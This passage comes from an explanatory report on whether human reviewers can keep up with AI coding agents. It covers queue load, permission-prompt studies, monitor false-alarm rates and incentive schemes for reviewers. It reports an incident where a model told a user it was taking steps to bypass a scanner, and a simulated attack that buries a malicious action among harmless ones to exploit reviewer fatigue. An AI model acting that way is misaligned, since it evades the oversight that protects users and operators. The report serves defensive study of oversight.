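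This is the expected result if review was the bottleneck and the company then let work bypass it. It does not prove that explanation, because the company was also changing its tools and working methods, and the study had no second company for comparison. Output doubled despite review, but it might not have if the company had required a careful human review of every change.

He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as written with AI took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to the end of the process, after they accounted for the author, the month and the size of the change. This is weak evidence about the queue, because both kinds of pull request waited for the same reviewers, and a delay that affected both equally would not show up in the comparison. The extra time may mean that reviewers found the AI-written changes harder to judge.

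The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they do not capture faults that nobody has noticed yet, service failures, or code that is hard to maintain. A rare, expensive failure, the kind that matters most at the made-up company, could easily leave these measures unchanged.

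### Is the pattern the same elsewhere?

Delays are not always longer in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares pull requests from five coding agents with human ones. The agents' pull requests merged faster on average, possibly because their changes were smaller and more focused. Pull requests from four of the five agents also drew more comments on average than human ones, so the speed did not simply come from reviewers ignoring them.

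In other projects, pull requests may close quickly because they get less review, so a short wait doesn't prove that a project has enough reviewers. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. They closed faster than those written by people alone or by AI alone. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing received approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

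*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a wider group of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate hardly changed over the period. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it.

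The rate was much lower for a group the study calls fleet operators, falling below 30%. But these contributors already received less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use, when their rate was only about 50%. The rate also fell less, to about 40%, in projects that were active throughout. The results fit the idea that review is less common where output is highest, but they do not show whether reviewers were too busy or the projects had decided that review was unnecessary.

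In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers described how they cope when there is too much to read. Some judged an agent's work by the plan it had written beforehand, assuming the agent had followed it. Others relied on test results instead of reading the code, or skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes. When an agent used a programming library they did not know, some simply trusted it. One developer said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast" and began writing detailed specifications instead, so the agent had fewer decisions to make.

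These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. The researchers did not measure how much time the shortcuts saved or how many faults they let through. Experienced users described a conflict between speed and careful review, but interviews cannot show how much review slowed anyone down.

### Choices when reviewers cannot keep up

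Hiring more reviewers is the only option that maintains both the volume of work and the amount of human checking. It makes most sense when mistakes are expensive and reviewers can learn the work quickly. At the made-up company, four reviewers sharing a queue could check 10% of actions with an average wait of about two minutes. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to less than half a minute, but would cost $60 an hour and save only about $16 an hour in delays. The hire might still be justified because reviewers could catch more harm with 20 requests an hour each instead of 25.

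The number of agents can grow much faster than the number of people qualified to review their work. A company can start another 50 agents in an afternoon, but a new reviewer may need months to learn how its systems work. Having its engineers do the reviewing is quicker, but their own work then suffers, and that loss should count as part of the wage in the cost formula.

Reviewing less costs little and takes effect immediately. Reviews of randomly chosen actions cost the made-up company more than they save, so it gains by dropping them, as long as it still reviews riskier ones. The danger is that overloaded reviewers will decide what goes unchecked, by approving whatever is at the top of the queue. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of which code people no longer look at.

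If engineers stop reading most of the code, over time fewer of them may understand it when something breaks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, warns that overseers can lose the skills they need. It suggests reserving some decisions for people to keep them in practice.

Automated review can grow with the number of agents, at a tiny fraction of the cost of human reading. That is a strong argument for it where there would otherwise be no review, but a weaker one where a careful person could do the work, since researchers have only begun to test how well automated code reviewers find faults. It also doesn't remove the human bottleneck if people must look at everything the machine flags. At the made-up company, a monitor that flagged 3% of actions would fill all of one reviewer's time, and the queue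 would become very long well before the flag rate reached 3%.

Better tools for reviewers can partly relieve the bottleneck. Reid and colleagues recommend software that searches, groups and summarises the records of what agents did. If such a tool cut the average review from two minutes to one, it would halve the load and reduce waiting time by even more. A reviewer at 95% load would drop to 47.5%, and the average wait would fall from 38 minutes to less than one. However, the summary might leave out the detail that would have made the reviewer say no.

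### Slowing or halting the agents

The remaining choice is to reduce the amount of work that needs checking, which a single company can do with little loss. When the made-up company has one reviewer and its agents must wait for approval, 15 busy agents produce as much finished work as 50. Switching off the other 35 loses no output, on average, and removes pressure on the reviewer to hurry. If the agents do not wait, slowing them reduces output, but it also reduces the amount of unchecked work. Letting agents run unchecked makes sense only for work worth more than the expected loss, which averages $1 per action.

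A company may also need to stop an AI system because its checks target the wrong problems, even if reviewers have plenty of time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused some staff members' access to a model trained to work on its own for long periods, after the model failed in ways that tests before its release to staff had not revealed. IT Brief UK reports that in one incident the model told the user it was taking steps to bypass a scanner.

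OpenAI used the failures to write new tests, trained the model further and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, because checking only whether each action is allowed can miss a series of permitted steps that leads to harm. OpenAI wanted its monitors to assess what outcome the sequence was working towards. The new system can pause a session if the model seems to be getting around an instruction or a safety limit. OpenAI then restored limited access.

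The pause gave OpenAI time to build a different kind of check, which is an advantage over adding reviewers to the old one. But OpenAI does not attribute the failures to overloaded reviewers in its account. Having people examine whole sequences would also increase their workload. If reading one long session takes ten minutes, a person can check six an hour. An automated monitor can do the first reading, but then people again review only what it flags.

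Slower development of new AI models would give evaluators more time with each one, much as fewer requests give a reviewer more time for each. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) links the company's work on stronger monitoring and containment to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace across the industry in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, published by the news agency ANI the same month, lists his three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

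The usual objection to slowing down is that a company that does so alone will lose ground to its competitors. Customers may move to a faster rival, and the most careful developers may end up with the least influence over how the technology develops. The main reply is coordination, because a company loses less by slowing down if its rivals do too. According to ANI, Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match that commitment. Those pledges let outsiders see more of what the companies do, but they do not commit either company to a particular pace.

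For a company that merely uses agents, the objection is weaker if competitors also require human approval, because extra agents would only lengthen their review queues. It is stronger if competitors drop the requirement. The company He and colleagues studied relaxed human review, doubled its output per developer and saw no obvious fall in quality. A more cautious rival would have looked slow, at least until a hidden fault emerged. Pausing only the least urgent agents is a reasonable compromise, since it frees reviewers for the work customers are waiting for.

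### Signs that reviewers are overloaded

Reviewers can be overloaded for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong. The company that He and colleagues studied officially measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which rose while careful human review became rarer. Reid and colleagues list six things that organisations should track instead. They do not explain how to interpret each one, even though a change in any of them could have more than one cause.

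| Measure | Change that may indicate overload | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of requests in the queue | Requests wait longer each week | A few hard cases need a specialist |
| Approvals per hour | The rate rises above what reviewers managed when they had time | Requests have become simpler, or the tools have improved |
| Dwell time, or how long a reviewer spends on a request | It falls although requests are as complicated as before | Reviewers have become more experienced |
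| Escalation rate | It rises because reviewers pass on decisions they have no time for, or falls because escalating takes effort | The agents have started doing different work |
| Override rate, or how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposed | It falls towards zero | The agents make fewer mistakes |
| Detection rate for seeded errors, which the company plants on purpose | It falls when the queue is long | The planted errors have become harder to spot |

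Several measures tracked together are more informative than one. If approvals per hour rise while dwell time and overrides fall, reviewers may be approving by habit, or the agents may have improved. Habit is the more likely explanation if reviewers also catch a smaller share of planted errors of the same difficulty. Averages can also hide a bottleneck. The average wait may look acceptable even if the queue is empty at night and two hours long every afternoon, so the company should look at the busiest hours separately.

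Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that limit, the system should slow down, the company should pause low-priority agents, or more reviewers should step in. Agreeing on the response in advance matters because a manager with a deadline may otherwise ask the reviewers to work faster.

For waiting time, the queue formula gives a starting point. Rearranged, it shows the highest load that keeps the average wait within a chosen limit:

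maximum load = acceptable wait ÷ (acceptable wait + review time)

If the made-up company can accept an average wait of eight minutes, one reviewer can work at 80% load, or 24 requests an hour. If it can accept only four minutes, the maximum is 67%, or 20 requests an hour. These limits keep the queue short, but a reviewer may start to miss errors at a lower load. If the reviewer begins to miss planted errors at 15 requests an hour, the company should set the limit below 15, even if the queue is nearly empty.

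## Measuring what human reviewers catch

A company can test how much harm gets past human reviewers by showing them a request it knows to be harmful and recording what they do. Waiting times and approval rates don't measure this, though they can suggest that reviewers are overloaded. Anthropic ran such a test with users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and published the results in August 2026.

### One dangerous command per session

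Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had rejected. Because there were so many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points.

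People also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The drop is good evidence of fatigue or habit if the command appeared at a random point. Otherwise, the late group may have included more people who click through prompts quickly. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the command or say how many testers were in each group.

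The testers may have been less careful than developers at work. Nothing of their own was at risk, and a destructive command does little damage in a test environment, so some may have approved it knowingly. Developers may also spot an out-of-place command more easily because they know their own code. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual, and real harmful actions are often less obvious than the ones in this test.

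Anthropic, which sells the product, also reports the share of dangerous commands that the testers and the automatic check caught, but not the share of harmless commands they stopped. A reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%, so the result means little without the second figure. Still, developers working on their own code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automatic check. The doubts about the study make the size of the gap uncertain, but the automatic check would probably still catch more.

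### Evidence from real sessions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are clearly willing to say no. People reject plans for many reasons, though, such as disliking the approach or wanting to add a detail, so the 39% is a sign of engagement and not a measure of harm caught.

Many dangerous commands would never reach a reviewer. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

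Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and with the automatic check. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity, with overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check.

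These users were not randomly assigned to manual or automatic approval. People who keep manual approval may do riskier work, which would lead to more harm in their sessions under either system. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not publish how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode. If they flagged 5% of manual sessions and 15% of automatic ones, serious harm would occur in about 3.2 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 3.6 of every 1,000 automatic ones, reversing the order. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence to it.

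### Two smaller experiments

Reviewers caught far more in two studies with a higher share of bad requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach: they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

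These participants paid some attention to consequences. Although 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% approved a public post announcing that they were travelling. But an action can overreach without doing harm, and someone who lets the assistant confirm a flight may simply be glad of the help.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the harm is hard to see in the request itself. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks for permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by knowing where the contents came from.

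Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in a sentence. People who used it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

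| Study and method of approval | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Good requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 50% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked steps and combined effect | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |

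None of these figures can be treated as the catch rate of human review, because the studies differ in the people, the tasks and the definition of a bad request. But the range is wide enough to change whether oversight is worth its cost. In the earlier example, where a monitor picks the 10% of actions that people review, oversight costs the made-up company $0.41 per action and saves $0.80 if reviewers never miss anything. If they catch 13.6% of the bad actions they see, it saves $0.11, and if they catch 75.8%, it saves $0.61. The company breaks even when reviewers catch about half, so it needs to measure its own reviewers' catch rate before it can tell whether they are worth the money.

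### Why people miss rare problems

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and a person approving a long series of routine commands from an AI agent may experience something similar.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find a target tend to give up each search sooner. At the made-up company, only one action in 10,000 is harmful, far below the lowest rate in that experiment. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of harmful actions at work than in experiments where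 half of all requests are unsafe. But reading a command is different from searching an image, so these percentages can't be applied directly.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues list it among several reasons why supervising an agent is hard. Another on their list is anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. An approval prompt encourages both, because it presents an action the agent has already selected and requires only a click to approve it.

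They connect these biases to the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and follows the situation less closely, yet must still step in when something unusual goes wrong. An engineer who no longer writes database commands will gradually get worse at judging the commands an agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. Some of their evidence for lasting decline comes from personal accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, so it is weaker than the evidence that people lose concentration within a session.

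Reviewers can also check actively and still miss a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 participants who ran tests and inspected an agent's outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Planted errors are therefore a better measure of what reviewers catch than the reviewers' own confidence.

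*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Careful code review does not make up for this, because running a command or reading a file can do harm that never appears in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and also face more prompts, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people more careful.

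### How extra requests can let more harm through

If reviewing requests reduces a reviewer's attention, each request a monitor sends leaves less attention for later ones. Turan simulated the consequences by comparing monitors that escalate different shares of an agent's actions.

Turan used the 125 agent actions from the labelling test, this time with a single set of labels: 42 safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that the monitor should block. The 83 actions in the last two groups count as dangerous. The monitor gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those at or above a threshold. The reviewer then reviews the escalated actions one after another. A dangerous action gets through if the monitor does not escalate it or if the reviewer approves it.

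With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points per review after the 25th, until it reaches the floor of 20% at the 65th. When the monitor escalates very little, most danger gets through because nobody reviews it. Lowering the escalation threshold helps at first, since a fresh reviewer catches nearly everything.

Beyond some point, sending more actions to the reviewer means catching fewer dangerous ones. Suppose the monitor escalates one more action near the start of a long session. Every later review moves back one place, and in 40 of them the reviewer becomes two percentage points less likely to catch a dangerous action. If half of those 40 actions are dangerous, the reviewer catches 0.4 fewer of them on average (20 × 0.02). The additional review therefore reduces harm only if the added action has more than a 40% chance of being dangerous. A useful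 monitor escalates the riskiest actions first, so lowering its threshold adds progressively safer actions, which eventually are too unlikely to be dangerous to make up for the others the reviewer misses.

At a capacity of 25, the best escalation rate let through 42% of the danger, while escalating everything let through 57%. The gap was similar at other capacities, with figures of 56% and 69% at a capacity of 10, and 22% and 39% at a capacity of 50.

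Fatigue alone does not produce this result. If the monitor could not tell dangerous actions from safe ones, escalating everything would still be best in this model, because each extra review would have at least a 20% chance of catching any danger present. Extra requests do damage when they push riskier ones further down the queue. The better a company's monitor ranks actions by risk, the more the company loses by sending reviewers the lowest-ranked ones.

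Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and presents the work as a reason to run a study on people. As a rough comparison, Anthropic's testers also got worse with more prompts, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the simulation probably understates how much harm gets through. Also, two-thirds of the simulated actions are dangerous, a far higher share than most reviewers would face.

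An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, this attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions if the monitor escalates 88% of routine actions. If the monitor escalates 26%, the reviewer stays fresh until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions. The more selective monitor only delays the problem, because by about 250 harmless actions the attack works equally well against both.

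### What it costs to keep people attentive

Economists offer an explanation based on incentives rather than tiredness. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When an AI system rarely fails, a reviewer who checks carefully will almost always find nothing wrong. The more reliable the system becomes, the more an employer must pay to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. A company might reasonably accept occasional failures without review, delay using the system, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

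Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI system makes an error with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see. Effort costs the reviewer c(e), and it catches an error, if there is one, with probability q(e). The final output is correct with probability

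accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. The reviewer gains the most at the effort level where a little more effort costs exactly as much as it brings in:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and c′(e) is how much that extra effort costs. The payment is multiplied by p because effort matters only when the AI system has made an error.

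In a simple case, q(e) = e and c(e) = ½e² dollars. The reviewer's best choice of effort is then R × p, up to the maximum of 1. To get half of full effort, the employer must pay $5 per correct output if the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $5,000 if it is wrong 0.01% of the time. That effort costs the reviewer only $0.125. Nearly all the money is for outputs that were already correct.

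Yin and colleagues prove that for a reviewer indifferent to risk, any payment that depends linearly on accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/p. More complicated formulas, such as a large bonus for a perfect month, may slow the growth, but the payment needed to sustain any fixed level of effort still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

The proof relies on assumptions that real workplaces only partly meet. It assumes that payments cannot be negative, which rules out fines, and that the reviewer cares only about money and effort. Many people also take pride in careful work or worry about causing an accident, and employers have some evidence of effort, such as how long a reviewer spends on a request. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it gives no data on real reviewers. The model is best read as an explanation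 of why bonuses for overall accuracy work badly, not as a forecast of wages.

Human review is difficult when errors are both rare and unpredictable. Knowledge at Wharton therefore recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, rather than systems that are equally reliable at everything. Reviewers can then concentrate on the weak areas, where errors are more common and checking is more likely to be worthwhile.

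### Is human review the problem, or its design?

Mitchell and colleagues accept that people supervise agents badly now, but they blame the way developers and companies have set up the task. Today's systems present their activity in their own terms, at a speed and volume nobody can follow, and users must then make a decision. Users also have to judge whether each step is safe while getting their work done. In their view, a person in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if they can independently see what is happening in it.

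Reports of real accidents support part of this argument. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in the script. In some cases, then, attention alone would not have been enough. These numbers do not measure how often review fails, because people seldom file a report when it works.

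The study by Hossain and colleagues is more direct evidence, since it changed the display and kept the task the same. Better information cut approvals of unsafe requests by more than half, and most of that reduction came from adding facts to the display. After statistical adjustment, the final display did 7.9 percentage points better than a plain log, but the uncertainty range ran from almost 20 points better to about 4 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several files, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Even with the best display, they approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests overall, in a short session where half the requests were unsafe.

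One objection to this view is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to assess, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often as one step in a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these tools help, but point out that no display can prevent tiredness at the end of a long shift, and that explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting.

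Bad design and human limits are hard to separate, because a good design is largely one that allows for the limits. The practical disagreement is over how much redesign can help. No study here tested a well-designed display over a full working day with harm as rare as it is at the made-up company. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect better design to help, but not to assume it will make people reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

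### Fewer and larger decisions

The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate. They would leave anything that needs no human judgement to automatic checks. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code fits this advice, because a plan is a single larger decision whose effects the user can understand. But the agent may not follow an approved plan, and reviewing a batch of changes afterwards is too late to prevent an irreversible step.

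Yan's experiment suggests that giving reviewers fewer prompts does not automatically improve their decisions. In one version, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed all 18 actions. However, each session involved only about two minutes of decision time, so fatigue had little chance to build up.

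In another version, participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

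Yan cautions that the last comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" did not see those prompts. Late in recruitment, Yan also assigned new participants only to the group with rules. The rules saved less effort than one would expect from the number of prompts. Including the time spent writing rules, participants with rules spent 129 seconds on decisions, compared with 142 for those who approved everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving would be larger over hundreds of actions, but only "allow" and "never" rules decide actions in advance.

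### Planted test cases

Planting errors measures detection directly and may also improve it. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted errors canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Suppose a reviewer at the made-up company handles 24 requests an hour and one in 50 is a canary. In a month of 160 hours, the reviewer sees about 77 canaries, which cost $154 to review. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, the company can estimate the true rate to within about nine percentage points. Without canaries, a reviewer of randomly chosen actions would see a harmful one only about every two and a half months.

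The tests also make harmful requests more common in what reviewers see, raising their share from 0.01% to about 2%. Wolfe's experiments suggest that people search more carefully when they find what they are looking for more often. Reviewers may also reject more harmless requests, so the company should track how often they do that as well as how often they catch harmful ones.

Planted errors can also solve the payment problem. Yin and colleagues propose turning a share ρ of tasks into tests with deliberately wrong AI answers, and paying the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. In the simple case above, the level of effort that is best for the reviewer becomes ρ × b, which does not depend on how often the AI system makes mistakes. If 5% of tasks are tests and the bonus is $10, the reviewer puts in half of full effort and the employer pays an average of $0.25 per task, plus the cost of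 making the tests. Getting the same effort with bonuses for accuracy would cost about $50 per task if the AI system were wrong 1% of the time.

The tests work only if reviewers cannot tell them from real work. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past, which look natural but are in limited supply, or altering correct answers, which is easier but may produce odd-looking errors. Their experiments used real data sets but simulated workers who followed the model's assumptions, so the results do not show how people would respond. A company must also make sure that no damage results if a reviewer approves a test, for example by changing only the text of the prompt, as in Anthropic's method.

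### Rotation and rewards

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long tasks among several people, and rotation between work with and without AI. Rotation interrupts long periods of approving and gives reviewers practice in the work they are judging. The recommendations draw on research in other fields, and the paper does not test them on people who oversee agents. Anthropic's figures suggest that breaks could help, but only to a limited extent. Even if rotation kept all reviewers as alert as the testers were early in a session, the reviewers would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands. A company with similar results needs to improve its prompts before it works on its shift schedule.

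Rewards have some experimental support. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that incentives for checking AI advice improved the joint performance of people and AI. The incentives also increased mental effort, and participants completed fewer tasks. That is a problem for a company short of reviewers, because people who check more carefully handle fewer requests an hour and the queue grows.

A company could instead pay only for real faults that reviewers find. This avoids paying for outputs that were already correct, but the reward has to be large to have an effect. In the simple case above, with one harmful action in 10,000, a reviewer would need to be offered $5,000 per catch to make half of full effort. A reviewer who checked 30 random actions an hour at that level of effort would earn the reward about once in 667 hours. Few people would stay alert for a bonus that arrives every four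 months. Some might report harmless actions as harmful to collect it, so someone else would have to verify each claim. Planted tests allow smaller, more frequent rewards.

Removing bad incentives may be easier than adding good ones. Mitchell and colleagues advise companies to drop targets that reward people for volume of output, and to keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when a request is approved. That separation is difficult with coding agents, because the developer who receives a permission prompt is usually the person waiting for the agent to finish.

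## Setting the alarm threshold when harm is rare

The threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm largely determines how many requests reviewers face. Lowering it catches more harmful actions but produces more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, found a similar trade-off across most of them.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the made-up company's agents take one million actions, about six months' work, and 100 of them are harmful. The company can run its monitor at a strict setting, which flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones, or at a sensitive setting, which flags 8.5% and misses 6.6%. (These error rates, unlike the company's other figures, are real measurements from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.)

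Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the share of alarms that are real:

share of alarms that are real = b × (1 − m) ÷ (b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The numerator is the share of all actions that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged. For the strict setting, the result is 0.000083 ÷ (0.000083 + 0.0040), or about 2%.

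| | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 83 | 93 |
| All alarms | About 4,080 | About 85,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 49 | 1 in 911 |
| Review time at two minutes each | 136 hours | 2,836 hours |
| Review cost | $8,200 | $170,200 |

Published tests of monitors often hide this problem because they contain far more harm than real work does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in the eleven evaluations they examined. They also tested several detectors that search the record of an agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector ranks a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one 88% of the time, which is a good score by the usual measure.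 But only 7.6% of its alarms would be real if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, and only 0.4% if they hijacked 0.1%.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how closely harmless sessions resemble attacks. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of the same detector's alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A company whose engineers often delete databases for good reasons will therefore get more false alarms than it would expect from a test on routine work.

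Running a monitor on a better model can greatly reduce false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, with two language models on one set of recorded runs. With Llama 3.3, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 32% of the alarms would be real with Claude, compared with 9.6% with Llama.

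Some researchers now adjust their results for how rare harm is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) calculates the share of alarms that are real at a base rate of 8%, which it takes from the rate of malicious user queries for lack of a better figure. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its alarms are real. A monitor that just met both standards would have a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. At the made-up company, where harm is much rarer, only about one in 370 of that monitor's alarms would be real.

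### The cost of one more catch

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth reviewing. At the strict setting, the company pays $8,200 to catch 83 harmful actions, or about $99 for each $10,000 loss it prevents. The sensitive setting costs about $1,800 per harmful action caught, which also seems worthwhile compared with a $10,000 loss.

That average is misleading, because the strict setting would have caught most of those actions for much less. Moving to the sensitive setting adds about 81,000 alarms and 2,700 hours of review but catches only ten more harmful actions. Each extra catch takes about 260 hours and costs $15,600, more than the $10,000 loss it prevents.

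The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they recognised only half of the harmful actions they saw, each extra catch would cost $31,200. The number of alarms could also affect how well they review. Reviewers get about four alarms an hour under the strict setting and 85 under the sensitive one, enough to occupy nearly three people full-time. If the extra alarms reduced their catch rate from 60% to below 53%, the sensitive setting would stop less harm than the strict one.

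### Deriving the threshold

Most monitors allow more than two settings, so the company needs a general rule. It can start from a single action. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when

chance of harm × cost of a miss > chance of no harm × cost of a false alarm

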